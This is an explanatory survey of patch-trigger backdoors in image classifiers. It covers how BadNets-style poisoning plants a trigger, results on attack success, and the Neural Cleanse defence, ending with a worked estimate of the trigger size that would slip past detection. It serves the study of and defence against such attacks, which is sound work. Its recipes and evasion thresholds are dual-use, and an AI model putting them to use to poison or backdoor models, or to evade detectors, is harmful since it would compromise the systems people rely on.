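# Patch-trigger backdoors in image classifiers and the problem of the unknown trigger

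## How a patch-trigger backdoor is planted in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of road sign. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the classifier. A backdoored model labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a secret mark, called the trigger, the model gives a wrong label that suits the attacker. The usual test case is a patch trigger, which overwrites only one limited region of the picture, such as a few pixels in a corner. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) wrote in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that they knew of no backdoor attack on a deep neural network before *BadNets*.

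A neural network computes its output from the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers that govern this arithmetic are its weights. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. To set the weights, the trainer takes images x₁, x₂, … with labels z₁, z₂, … and looks for weights Θ that make the sum of L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ) over all images small. F_Θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the label. The loss does not depend on whether the label is correct, so if somebody labels pictures of stop signs "speed limit", training fits those labels like any others.

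### The user and the trainer

The threat model in *BadNets* has two parties, a user who wants a trained network and a trainer who supplies it. In 2017 training a large network often took weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud service to do it or started from a network that somebody else had trained. When the user outsources training, they send the trainer a description of the network that specifies the number of layers, their size and the activation functions, and the trainer sends back the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the returned network on a validation set that the trainer never sees and accept it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold a*.

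A malicious trainer therefore has two conditions to meet. The network must reach a* on validation images that the trainer has not seen, and it must classify every input with the trigger differently from an honestly trained network. Within those limits, the trainer may do almost anything, including adding images, changing labels, altering the learning rate or writing weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture, which the user has specified. An attacker who could change it would add a second network to detect the trigger. In 2017, it was an open question whether ordinary training could build that detector into the weights of the user's specified network.

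In the other version of the attack, the user downloads a trained network from a public collection and adapts it to a new task. Gu and colleagues found that 22 of the 39 models in one such collection, the Caffe Model Zoo, had no checksum, a short fingerprint that lets a user confirm that a file is the original. Another model's listed checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under the model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack. Tran and colleagues later studied a weaker attacker, who has no access to the training run and only adds corrupted images to the user's training data.

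Testing on clean images cannot expose the backdoor. Validation accuracy is averaged over images without the trigger, so a network can score perfectly and still misclassify triggered images as the attacker intends. A larger validation set does not help, because it only measures the same accuracy more precisely. Testing on triggered images would quickly reveal the backdoor, but the user does not know what the trigger is.

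Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a backdoor with random mislabeling on simple classifiers, not deep networks. In each attack, they corrupted a fifth of their training images of handwritten digits. Random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on clean test images by 7.05 percentage points, a drop that any validation test would reveal. A backdoor triggered by a white 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner lowered it by only 0.25 points, and the model assigned 98.84% of the test images with the square to the attacker's class. On pictures of clothing, a backdoor at the same rate of corruption lowered the accuracy of a linear support vector machine by 3.3 points. But a loss of that size looks like the result of an ordinary weak model, so it gives the user no reason to suspect a trigger.

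### Stamping, relabelling and training

A patch trigger has two parts, and one line of arithmetic puts them on an image. In the notation of Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a defence from 2019 that searches a finished model for its trigger, the triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

at every pixel. The clean image is x. The mask m holds one number per pixel position, which applies to all colour channels alike, and the pattern Δ holds a colour for each position. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the original colour, and where m is 0 the image stays as it was. Take a white 3×3 square in the corner of an image of 32×32 pixels. The mask is 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015; the pattern is white at those nine, and its values elsewhere do not matter, since the mask multiplies them by zero. The mask thus fixes the size, outline and place of the patch, and the pattern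 fixes its texture.

An opaque patch needs only values of 0 and 1 for m. Values in between mix the two images, as in the "Blended" attack, which is often tested alongside BadNets. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses the same corner patch for this attack at a weight of 0.2, so the picture underneath shows through.

The attacker first chooses a trigger and, in the most common version, a target label, which is the class that triggered images should receive. The attacker then randomly selects a fraction of the training images, called the poisoning rate, and stamps the trigger onto each one using the formula. The attacker also changes the labels of these images to the target, so a stamped photograph of a horse is labelled "bird" if "bird" is the target. The attacker then trains the network on the whole training set in the ordinary way.

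The details vary between studies. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and kept the originals, and in some runs they had to adjust the step size and batch size to get training to converge. Khan and Abusaqer stamped the original images instead of copies, and chose only images from outside the target class, so that every new label was false. Poisoning rates of 5% to 20% are common, but much lower rates can work. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. They needed 250 corrupted images, 0.5% of the training set, to make a network misclassify about 90% of the triggered test images from one class.

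Ordinary training installs the rule because detecting the patch is an easy way to lower the loss on all the stamped images. They show horses, ships and frogs, and the one thing they have in common is the patch, which always comes with the same label. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in the network's last layer, which computes the score of the target class t as w·f(x′) + b. Here f(x′) is the list of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the stamped image, w is the weight vector of class t and b is a constant. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to w is (p − 1)·f(x′), where p is the probability that the network currently gives to class t. Early in training p is close to 0, and since training moves against the gradient, each stamped image adds a portion of its own features to w. This effect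 fades only as p nears 1. Meanwhile, the clean images, which are the majority and carry true labels, raise the loss whenever the network applies the rule to pictures without the patch, so the rule it ends up learning depends on the patch.

### Measuring the attack

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on images without the trigger. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's target class. Khan and Abusaqer compute the ASR only on images whose true class is not the target. Otherwise, even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

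An attack succeeds if triggered images receive the labels the attacker intended. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image should receive the same target label. An all-to-all attack assigns a different wrong label to each class, usually by sending class i to class i + 1 and the last class to the first. *BadNets* also describes a narrower single-target attack, which causes triggered images from one chosen class to be labeled as one other class.

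An all-to-all attack is more demanding than an all-to-one attack, in which the network only has to detect the patch. In an all-to-all attack, the network must also recognise the object under the patch and shift the label by one, so the attack usually fails if the network misclassifies the object. Results in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the all-to-one BadNets model had an ASR of 97.17%, above its clean accuracy of 91.29%, while the all-to-all model had an ASR of 89.15%, just below its clean accuracy of 90.88%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, the all-to-all ASR was only 46.56%, compared with 96.03% for all-to-one.

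### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, and a small network that classifies them with 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. They tried two triggers, both in the bottom-right corner: a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. That corner is dark in every clean MNIST image, so none of them could activate the backdoor by accident.

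They ran the single-target attack with the single-pixel trigger for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On triggered images, an error meant that the network failed to give the attacker's label, and the highest error rate among the 90 networks was 0.09%. In the all-to-all attack, the average error was 0.48% on clean images, against 0.50% for the honest network, and 0.56% on triggered images. Poisoning more of the training images lowered the triggered error and raised the clean error, but 10% was enough for the attack to work. When they plotted the filters in the first layer, which are small pattern detectors applied to every image, some seemed to be dedicated to detecting the trigger.

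The traffic-sign experiments were closer to a real use than the digit experiments, which were a toy problem. The network learned from a set of 8,612 American images to find signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign and scaled to match the sign's size in the photograph. The attack was meant to make the network label stop signs as speed limits, and it worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower.

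Average clean accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for these three networks, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. All three would probably pass a validation test that measures only average accuracy. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might have questioned this drop. It would have been a reason to reject the model, but not evidence that a bomb sticker was the trigger.

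Another version of the attack aimed to make the network give a random wrong label to any sign with a trigger. The backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of the signs with a yellow square, while a network without the backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of the same images, so the square by itself did little harm. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph proves little about the effects of distance, weather or angle, but it shows that a trigger pasted into images by software can also work as a physical object.

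The last experiment tested the download scenario. A user takes the backdoored network trained on American signs, keeps its convolutional layers (the part that extracts visual features) and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The new network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% of a network built the same way from an American model without the backdoor, so the user would have had no reason to suspect a problem. With the trigger, accuracy fell to 61.6%. The network built from the clean model also lost some accuracy when the trigger covered part of the sign, but it only fell to 70.2%, so the backdoor caused most of the drop.

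This result is weaker than the others because the trigger only causes the new network to make more mistakes, rather than to predict a chosen class. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened attack. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fire only when the trigger is present, and they multiplied the input weights of these neurons before passing on the model. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. Retraining on entirely clean data did not remove the backdoor in either case.

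### How the corner square became the standard test

None of the triggers in the 2017 experiments was quite the small white or checkered square in a corner that people now associate with "BadNets". The closest were the bright pixels on MNIST and the yellow square on the signs. Triggers still had no standard form a year later, when Tran and colleagues used a single pixel, an X or an L, and drew its colour and position at random for each attack. Two triggers they chose by hand were a grey pixel that could pass for cloud behind an aeroplane and a brown one that could pass for dirt on a car.

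*Neural Cleanse* uses a white square in the bottom-right corner as the trigger for all four of its BadNets models. Wang and colleagues chose it because it covers no important part of a face or sign, its shape and colour do not occur naturally in the images, and at about 1% of the picture it is hard to notice. The square measured 4×4 pixels on digits and traffic signs, which is 2% of a 28×28 digit image, 5×5 on one set of faces, and 24×24 on another set with larger images. The attack success rate was above 97% on all four tasks. These reasons are sensible for a clean experiment, but they also produce a small, solid trigger that always sits in the same place, and Wang and colleagues were testing a defence that looks for small triggers.

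*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) also uses the white square at the bottom right, as the trigger for both BadNets and Blended, the older attacks it uses as baselines. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a practical reason for using the checkerboard instead. A plain white 3×3 region can appear in an innocent photograph and set off the backdoor by chance, while closely alternating black and white pixels rarely do. The backdoor in that paper is hidden in the architecture rather than the weights, but the same reasoning applies to a trained backdoor. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) uses the checkerboard as its example of a BadNets trigger, in 3×3 and 2×2 pixel versions.

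*SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of trigger characteristics, calls the square a commonly used trigger and varies it across three colours, five positions and three sizes, from 4% to 8% of the image's width and height. Even the largest square is less than three pixels wide on a 32-pixel-wide image, so the variations stay close to the standard patch.

The name BadNets now covers several different patches. In *BadPatches* (2025), the trigger "adapted from BadNets" is a black 12×12-pixel square in the upper left corner. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a 3×3 patch of random colours at a randomly chosen position that stays fixed throughout the attack. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses a coloured 2×2 square. Two papers can therefore both report a successful defence against BadNets after testing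 on patches that differ in size, colour and position.

Papers from 2026 still use the small square as a baseline, usually alongside newer attacks that blend, warp or otherwise disguise the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) lists BadNets among four common attacks, with 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, define its trigger as a small white square that replaces a patch of the image. Ready-made software is probably one reason papers still use the square. The BadNets attack in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, a white 3×3 corner patch on CIFAR-10, follows the default settings of BackdoorBox, a public backdoor toolbox. Yu, Fang and colleagues used a similar package, BackdoorBench, for most of a collection of 5,124 backdoored models. The white square is one of ten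 attacks planted during training in that collection, and 360 of the models have one of eight other patches as their trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy treat 3×3 pixels as the normal size and 7×7 as the variation. On CIFAR-10, the larger patch raised the ASR of their undefended BadNets model from 97.17% to 98.99%, but its clean accuracy was 82.31% instead of 91.29%.

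## What the defender cannot know about the trigger

A real attacker need not use the small corner square, because a network can be trained to respond to many other marks. In *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, Koffas (2021) looked at triggers from earlier papers, including random noise and the stickers from *BadNets*. All of them had worked, so he concluded that the attacker has plenty of freedom to choose a pattern.

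The defender usually has only the finished model and some clean images, which do not show the trigger. A mark that never appears in clean images is easier for the network to learn, so the attacker has a good reason to choose one that the defender's images cannot reveal. In *SoK*, black squares in the corners of MNIST digits had a low attack success rate because those corners are already black, and the network could not tell the square from the background.

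A defender who also has the poisoned training set is much better off, because it contains examples of the trigger. Tran and colleagues stamped a trigger on 250 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, then found those images through the strong trace that the trigger left in the features the network computed. Koffas calls access to such data a very strong assumption, and a user who outsources training or downloads a model does not have the data. Some defenders have less than a model and clean images. For example, a customer who can only send pictures to an online service cannot inspect the model's weights.

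### Counting the possible triggers

The simplest masks are squares. On a 32×32-pixel image, a square of side s fits in (33 − s)² places, so there are 1² + 2² + … + 32² = 11,440 possible squares of all sizes. A defender could try them all by stamping each one in white onto 100 clean images. This takes about 1.1 million runs of the network, which is a small job for a modern graphics processor. Including every upright rectangle brings the total to only 278,784 masks.

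If the mask can have any shape, each of the 1,024 pixels can be in or out of it, so there are 2^1024 possible masks (about 10^308), too many for any computer to try one by one.

Texture causes the same problem even when the defender knows the mask exactly. A pixel has three colour channels of 8 bits each, so it can take 2^24 colours, about 17 million. A 3×3 patch can therefore have 2^216 textures, about 10^65. Trying all 11,440 squares in white finds the trigger only if the model also responds to white. A defender could perhaps test every possible single-pixel trigger, about 17 billion cases, but each additional pixel in the patch multiplies the number of textures by 17 million.

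These counts treat two patches as different even if they differ by only one shade in one pixel, though a network will usually respond to both in the same way. There are too many patterns to try them all, but a search guided by the model's responses may still work.

### What the attacker has to achieve

Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO*, a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, write the attacker's task as a minimisation:

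min E[ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t)], over r in R and f in F

Here x ⊕ r is a clean image x with the trigger r on it, t is the target label, and the loss ℓ is small when the model f assigns the triggered image to t. The set F contains the models that behave almost normally on clean images, for example those whose outputs differ on average by at most a small amount from those of a model without a backdoor. The set R contains the triggers that meet the attacker's own limits on shape, position and visibility. The defender can check on clean images whether a model plausibly belongs to F, but does not know R. Any assumption a defence makes about the trigger is in effect a guess at R, and how accurate it can be depends on how much the attacker's circumstances limit the choice of trigger.

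The trigger has to be learnable and leave clean accuracy intact, and usually it has to escape notice. If the attacker wants to use it in front of a camera, it also has to work at different distances and angles.

### How large does a patch have to be?

*SoK* tested learnability by changing one property of the square at a time. Its four networks were pretrained on other images, and for three of them the experimenters retrained little more than the last layer. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the images and repeated each run five times. The square's size mattered more than the poisoning rate. With a black square in the bottom-right corner and a poisoning rate of 1%, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to more than 90% when the square's side grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. For AlexNet, an older network, on digits with a white corner square, the ASR stayed near 10% at the two smaller sizes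 and reached up to 80% at the largest.

Koffas trained his networks on CIFAR-10 and used far fewer poisoned images, but much larger patches. When he stamped a square in the middle of only 10 of the 50,000 training images, the ASR was 26.5% for a patch of 8×8 pixels, 60.27% for 11×11, 80.96% for 14×14 and 89.85% for 17×17. These are averages over three runs of one network. With 50 or more stamped images (at least 0.1% of the training set), every size worked well and patch size no longer mattered much.

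The largest square in *SoK* covers 0.64% of the image and the smallest in Koffas's experiments covers 6.25%, so the two size ranges do not overlap, and neither study gives a threshold below which a patch fails. Pang and colleagues provide evidence that no such threshold is reliable. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets trigger of one opaque pixel reached an ASR of 95.1%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 5 points. For most of the attacks they compared, enlarging the trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the ASR by less than 10 points. The stronger effect of size in *SoK* may come partly from the fixed layers, which cannot develop new detectors for a tiny patch. When *SoK* also fixed AlexNet's feature layers, the ASR fell to nearly zero, and the paper concluded that the attack works better when more of the network can change.

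In *Explainability Matters* (2021), which planted black squares of 1×1 to 4×4 pixels in medical images, attack success also grew with patch size, mainly beyond 2×2. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found the same trend on pairs of ImageNet classes, but notes that a large patch can cover the main object. Some of the extra errors then occur because the object is hidden, and a network without a backdoor would make them too.

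Making a trigger transparent limits the attacker more than making it small. When Pang and colleagues increased the transparency of their triggers, the ASR of most attacks dropped sharply past 60%  transparency. On larger photographs in ten classes, an opaque 3×3 patch had an ASR of 90.0%, while a 7×7 patch at 80% transparency had an ASR of 11.4%, about what guessing would give.

A patch need not be in one piece either. Pang and colleagues found that a 3×3 square at 80% transparency had an ASR of 72.4% on CIFAR-10, and that placing the nine pixels at random raised it to 97.6%. Koffas's scattered triggers and long, thin triggers also became more effective as they grew, much as his squares did. A defender therefore can't assume a compact patch on the grounds that it is easier to learn, since scattered pixels can be easier.

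### Poisoning rate and position

Stamping more of the training images nearly always raises the ASR. *BadPatches* measured the effect across a wide range of poisoning rates on V-MoE, a large vision model that cuts each picture into pieces and passes only half of them on for full processing. With the ordinary corner square, the ASR was 1.6% when 0.05% of the training images were stamped, 63.6% at a rate of 0.1%, 85.7% at 0.5% and 98.4% at 5%. E³, another model of the same family, reached 82.5% at a rate of 0.05%, though on a different and smaller dataset. An attacker who can poison a few per cent of the data can expect a high ASR on any of these models.

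No trigger position is best everywhere. In *SoK*, the smaller squares worked about equally well in all corners on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and worse in the middle. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, the attack worked reliably only in the middle. Koffas found no consistently better position in two of his three networks, while the third learned small squares more easily in the middle. Position probably matters for V-MoE because the model tends to drop pieces of background, and a corner patch is dropped with them. When the *BadPatches* attack split the square into sixteen 3×3 squares and put them on the most conspicuous parts of the picture, the ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.1% rose from 63.6% to 93.3% with the same number of altered pixels. A defender who knows the architecture might guess where a clever attacker would put the trigger, but an attacker with enough poisoned images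 can use the corner anyway.

The need to preserve clean accuracy does little to limit the attacker's choice of trigger. In *SoK*, the loss of clean accuracy was below 1 percentage point in almost all cases and about 2 points in the worst, ResNet on TinyImageNet. The loss grew with the poisoning rate. Koffas found no effect on clean accuracy even with patches of 17×17 pixels, more than a quarter of the image, though he never stamped more than 0.2% of the training set. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's model was 9 points less accurate with a 7×7 trigger than with a 3×3 one, but Koffas's result makes it unlikely that a large patch must cause such a loss.

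### Does the trigger have to be small to escape notice?

A large trigger can go unnoticed if it looks ordinary. Many defences assume that an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep the trigger small, which is reasonable for triggers that look out of place, such as a white square pasted on a photograph. But an attacker could also fool a backdoored face recognition system by wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, which would cover a good part of the face without looking odd. Koffas used his line-shaped triggers as a rough stand-in for sunglasses, and the network learned them about as easily as squares.

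How inconspicuous a trigger must be also depends on who sees the images and when. A malicious trainer can stamp the training images crudely because the customer never sees them, while an attacker who slips images into somebody else's dataset risks having them inspected. At test time, the trigger has to get past anyone watching the input, but many systems classify images with nobody watching. Researchers have not always used small triggers either. *SoK* lists patches from earlier papers that range from a single pixel to 25% of the image.

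So stealth rules out some large triggers but leaves many others. Attackers in experiments usually use small triggers, but they don't have to, because a large trigger can go unnoticed if it is an object that belongs in the scene.

### One object, many pixel patterns

A physical trigger looks different in every photograph. A square sticker that faces the camera and appears between 3 and 12 pixels wide in a 32×32 image can fill any of 6,585 squares, depending on its distance and its position in the frame. If the camera moves to the side, the square becomes a slanted quadrilateral, and sun or shade changes its colours. The attacker's one trigger therefore corresponds to thousands of combinations of mask and pattern.

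Variation in the trigger is a problem for the attacker too. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that the attack success rate is sensitive to differences in the trigger's appearance and location between training and use. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of trigger size on an object detector, a network that locates and labels several objects in a picture. They trained the detector with a 50×50-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 640×640 images. The attack succeeded in 87% of cases with the patch at its original size, and noticeably less often when the patch was smaller or larger at test time.

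To handle this variation, they photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into the training images at several sizes and places, so that the detector would learn the mug and not one exact set of pixels. Liu and colleagues also argue that faint triggers are a poor choice in the real world, because a camera may miss them and lighting or printing can spoil them. An attacker who works with real objects therefore has reason to prefer a clearly visible trigger that looks natural in its surroundings over the tiny, discreet patch we would expect from the argument from stealth. The exact figures for detectors may not apply to classifiers, but the optics are the same for both.

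### The planted trigger and the learned trigger

"The trigger" can mean the patch that the attacker stamped on the training images, or whatever now makes the model give the target label. These can differ because the training set usually contains no images with half the patch, or with the patch in a slightly different colour. Any rule that separates the stamped images from the clean ones therefore fits the data, including one that needs only a few of the patch's pixels and one that also accepts similar patches.

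In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a trigger that is a single number, the angle of rotation, which makes the looseness easy to see. They rotated some training images of traffic signs by 16 degrees and gave them the target label. They also rotated the other images by random angles between −10 and 10 degrees and kept the true labels, to teach the network to ignore other angles. The ASR was 99.97% on images rotated by 16 degrees and fell steeply at other angles, but some angles near 16 degrees still set off the backdoor fairly often. The network had learned a range of angles around the planted one, even with counterexamples in the training data.

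For patches, the evidence comes from trigger inversion, in which a program searches a trained model for a change to images that acts like a trigger. Pang and colleagues ran four trigger-inversion defences on BadNets models with an opaque 3×3 patch and compared the recovered masks with the planted one. The planted mask has nine pixels, while the values in the recovered masks added up to about 5 for Neural Cleanse and almost 18 for ABS. Pang and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of pixels in both masks by the number in either, which gives 1 for a perfect match, and got results between 0.25 and 0.70. They conclude that an attack aimed at one specific trigger "injects a trigger distribution", a family of related patterns that activate the backdoor.

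That inference may be somewhat too strong for these numbers. Neural Cleanse looks for small masks, so finding one shows at most that part of the patch is enough to activate the backdoor. The model may still respond more strongly to the whole patch. A mask of almost 18 could mean that the model accepts other patterns, or that the search included pixels that have no effect. The resized patches in *DETOUR* also show that the family of working triggers has limits, since a trigger that differs too much from the planted one loses much of its effect.

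The looseness helps the defender somewhat, because a search only has to find any member of the family, not one particular texture out of 10^65. It also means the defender may learn little about the size and shape of the real patch from a recovered pattern.

### Triggers that are not patches

The triggers at the far end of the range change the whole image. A blended trigger can cover all of it, as *BadPatches* did with a picture of Hello Kitty at 20% opacity. A warp shifts the pixels slightly, a filter alters all the colours, and the rotations in *BATT* tilt everything. Blending still fits the formula for patches, with a mask of 0.2 at every pixel. But no single mask and pattern can reproduce a warp, filter or rotation, because the new value of a pixel depends on the original image. A defender who searches only for a mask and a pattern therefore excludes them.

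Networks can learn these triggers as well. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with each type in turn. The ASR was 97.24% for the BadNets patch, 84.40% for blending, 96.81% for a warp and 99.70% for rotation. On traffic signs, the warp's ASR was only 67.66%. On V-MoE, the warp also needed many more poisoned images than the square did. Its ASR there was 2.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 82.1% at 5%. An attacker who can poison only a handful of images has some reason to prefer a patch to a warp, but that reason mostly disappears if the attacker can poison a few per cent of the training set.

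## First position: the trigger is small, so search for the smallest one

A defender cannot try every possible patch, but can change the images slightly, measure whether the model's prediction moves closer to a given label, and continue with the changes that work. This search finds a pattern for every label, even in a model without a backdoor, because changing enough pixels can lead any network to predict any label. The defender therefore needs a way to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary change that happens to work. Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, uses size and treats a label as suspicious if far fewer pixels need to change to reach it than to reach the other labels.

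### Why a backdoor makes one label easy to reach

Wang and colleagues describe the model as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving every image into the region for "stop sign" normally takes a large change, because the same change has to outweigh whatever each image shows. If the model has a backdoor that targets "stop sign", a small change is enough, because the trigger determines the label regardless of the rest of the image.

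To write this as an inequality, let |T| be the size of the trigger and t its target label. Let δ(i) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model give label i to every image. Then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

The left-hand part follows from the definitions. If the trigger sends every image to t, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger, even if the trigger covers the whole picture. The right-hand part, that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed for any other label, is an assumption about attackers. Wang and colleagues justify it by the attacker's need for stealth.

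The defender doesn't have to decide how many pixels count as small, because the search compares labels within the same model. If most labels need a change of about 60 pixels and one needs only 16, that label stands out, whatever the patch's shape, position or texture. An attacker can avoid this by enlarging the trigger until it matches the changes that other labels need, but a larger patch is usually easier to see. The search works the same way whether the backdoor came from corrupted training images or from someone altering the weights later.

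### Searching for the smallest mask

The search runs once for each label y. It looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, with x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

over the defender's clean images x. The first term is the classification loss, which is small when the model f gives label y to the altered images. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, multiplied by a weight λ. For an opaque patch, the L1 norm is simply the number of pixels it covers.

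The mask may take any value between 0 and 1, although the attacks Wang and colleagues had in mind use only 0 and 1. Continuous values let the program compute how a slight change at each position would affect the loss, and adjust the whole mask and pattern a little at every step. A half-transparent pixel adds 0.5 to the norm, so a faint trigger over the whole image has a large norm. A blend at 20% opacity on a 32×32 image has a norm of 204.8, compared with 9 for an opaque 3×3 square.

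If λ is too large, the search returns a tiny mask that fools the model on too few images. If λ is too small, the mask works but covers much of the image. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the recovered trigger works on more than 99% of clean images. But Xiang, Miller and colleagues had to choose λ carefully for each model in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (2020). On CIFAR-10, a poor choice gave either a small mask that missed the required success rate or a large, scattered one unrelated to the real trigger.

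The scan takes longer when the model has more labels. On a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, one search took 14.6 seconds on average and the full scan took 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then finishing those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for 100 others, chosen at random to see what an ordinary mask looks like in that model.

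### Deciding which mask is too small

The scan yields one norm per label, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of all the norms, measure how far each norm lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of label i is then

|sᵢ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where sᵢ is the norm for label i. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. A label counts as a target label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. The standard deviation itself would be a poor yardstick here, since one tiny mask would inflate it and so make itself look less unusual. The median hardly moves.

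About 2.3% of the values in a normal distribution fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the norms were independent and followed this distribution, a clean model with 43 labels would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they note that the real distribution is asymmetric, so the true rate could be quite different. But the calculation shows that an index above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor in a model with a thousand labels than in one with ten.

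### The tests on small squares

Wang and colleagues planted the white corner squares described earlier, which cover about 1% to 2% of the picture, in four models. They also scanned two face recognisers from the Trojan Attack paper. In that attack, which is newer than BadNets, the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the matching clean models. In each backdoored model, the target label needed a smaller mask than any other label.

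The scan also flagged one harmless label in a Trojan model and 23 in the face recogniser with 1,283 labels. A normal distribution would give about 29 false alarms in the face recogniser, but its clean version had none, so the rate of false alarms is hard to predict. In both cases the verdict on the model as a whole was still correct.

The recovered masks were close to the planted ones in the traffic-sign model and in the first face model, less so in the others:

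| Model | Labels | Planted square | Pixels in planted mask | Norm of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 4×4 | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 4×4 | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 5×5 | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24×24 | 576 | 171.11 |

In all four models, the recovered trigger appeared where the attacker had put the square and worked at least as well as the square did, with an ASR above 97.5%. In the models that use colour images, many of its pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, and the penalty on the mask removes pixels that the backdoor does not need.

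The two Trojan models had triggers of 3,481 and 3,598 pixels, about 7% of the image, but the recovered masks had norms of only 311.24 and 574.24. The masks looked different from the planted triggers and were in different parts of the image. The search had found a different, smaller trigger for the same backdoor. This is enough to detect the backdoor, but the recovered pattern is a poor guide to what the attacker used.

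When Wang and colleagues replaced the plain white square with one whose pixels had random colours, the scan still detected the backdoor in all four tasks. On traffic signs, it also detected triangles and checkerboards. These results support the claim that a defender searching for a small patch need not specify its outline or texture in advance.

### How small is small enough?

A published scan of a backdoored traffic-sign model shows how the rule works in numbers. The median norm over the 43 labels was 64.47, and the MAD, with the factor 1.4826 already in it, was 13.24. The target label had a norm of 16.12, so its anomaly index was

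(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

which is well above the threshold of 2.

The same figures give a rough estimate of where the rule would stop working. This calculation, which is not from Wang and colleagues, keeps the median and MAD fixed and changes only the norm for the target label. The scan would flag a full 6×6 mask (36 pixels), which would score (64.47 − 36) / 13.24 = 2.15, but miss a full 7×7 mask (49 pixels), which would score 1.17. The dividing line is at about 38 pixels, or 3.7% of a 32×32 image.

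In the method's defense, these are sizes of recovered masks, which may be smaller than the planted patches because the penalty prunes redundant pixels. A 7×7 patch would have to lose a little over a fifth of its pixels to be detected. If it shrank to 75%, as the 4×4 square on digits did, its mask would have a norm of 36.75 and an index of 2.09, just enough for detection. At 92%, as with the square on traffic signs, the index would be 1.47, and the scan would miss it. At 30%, as in the PubFig model, the scan would detect it easily.

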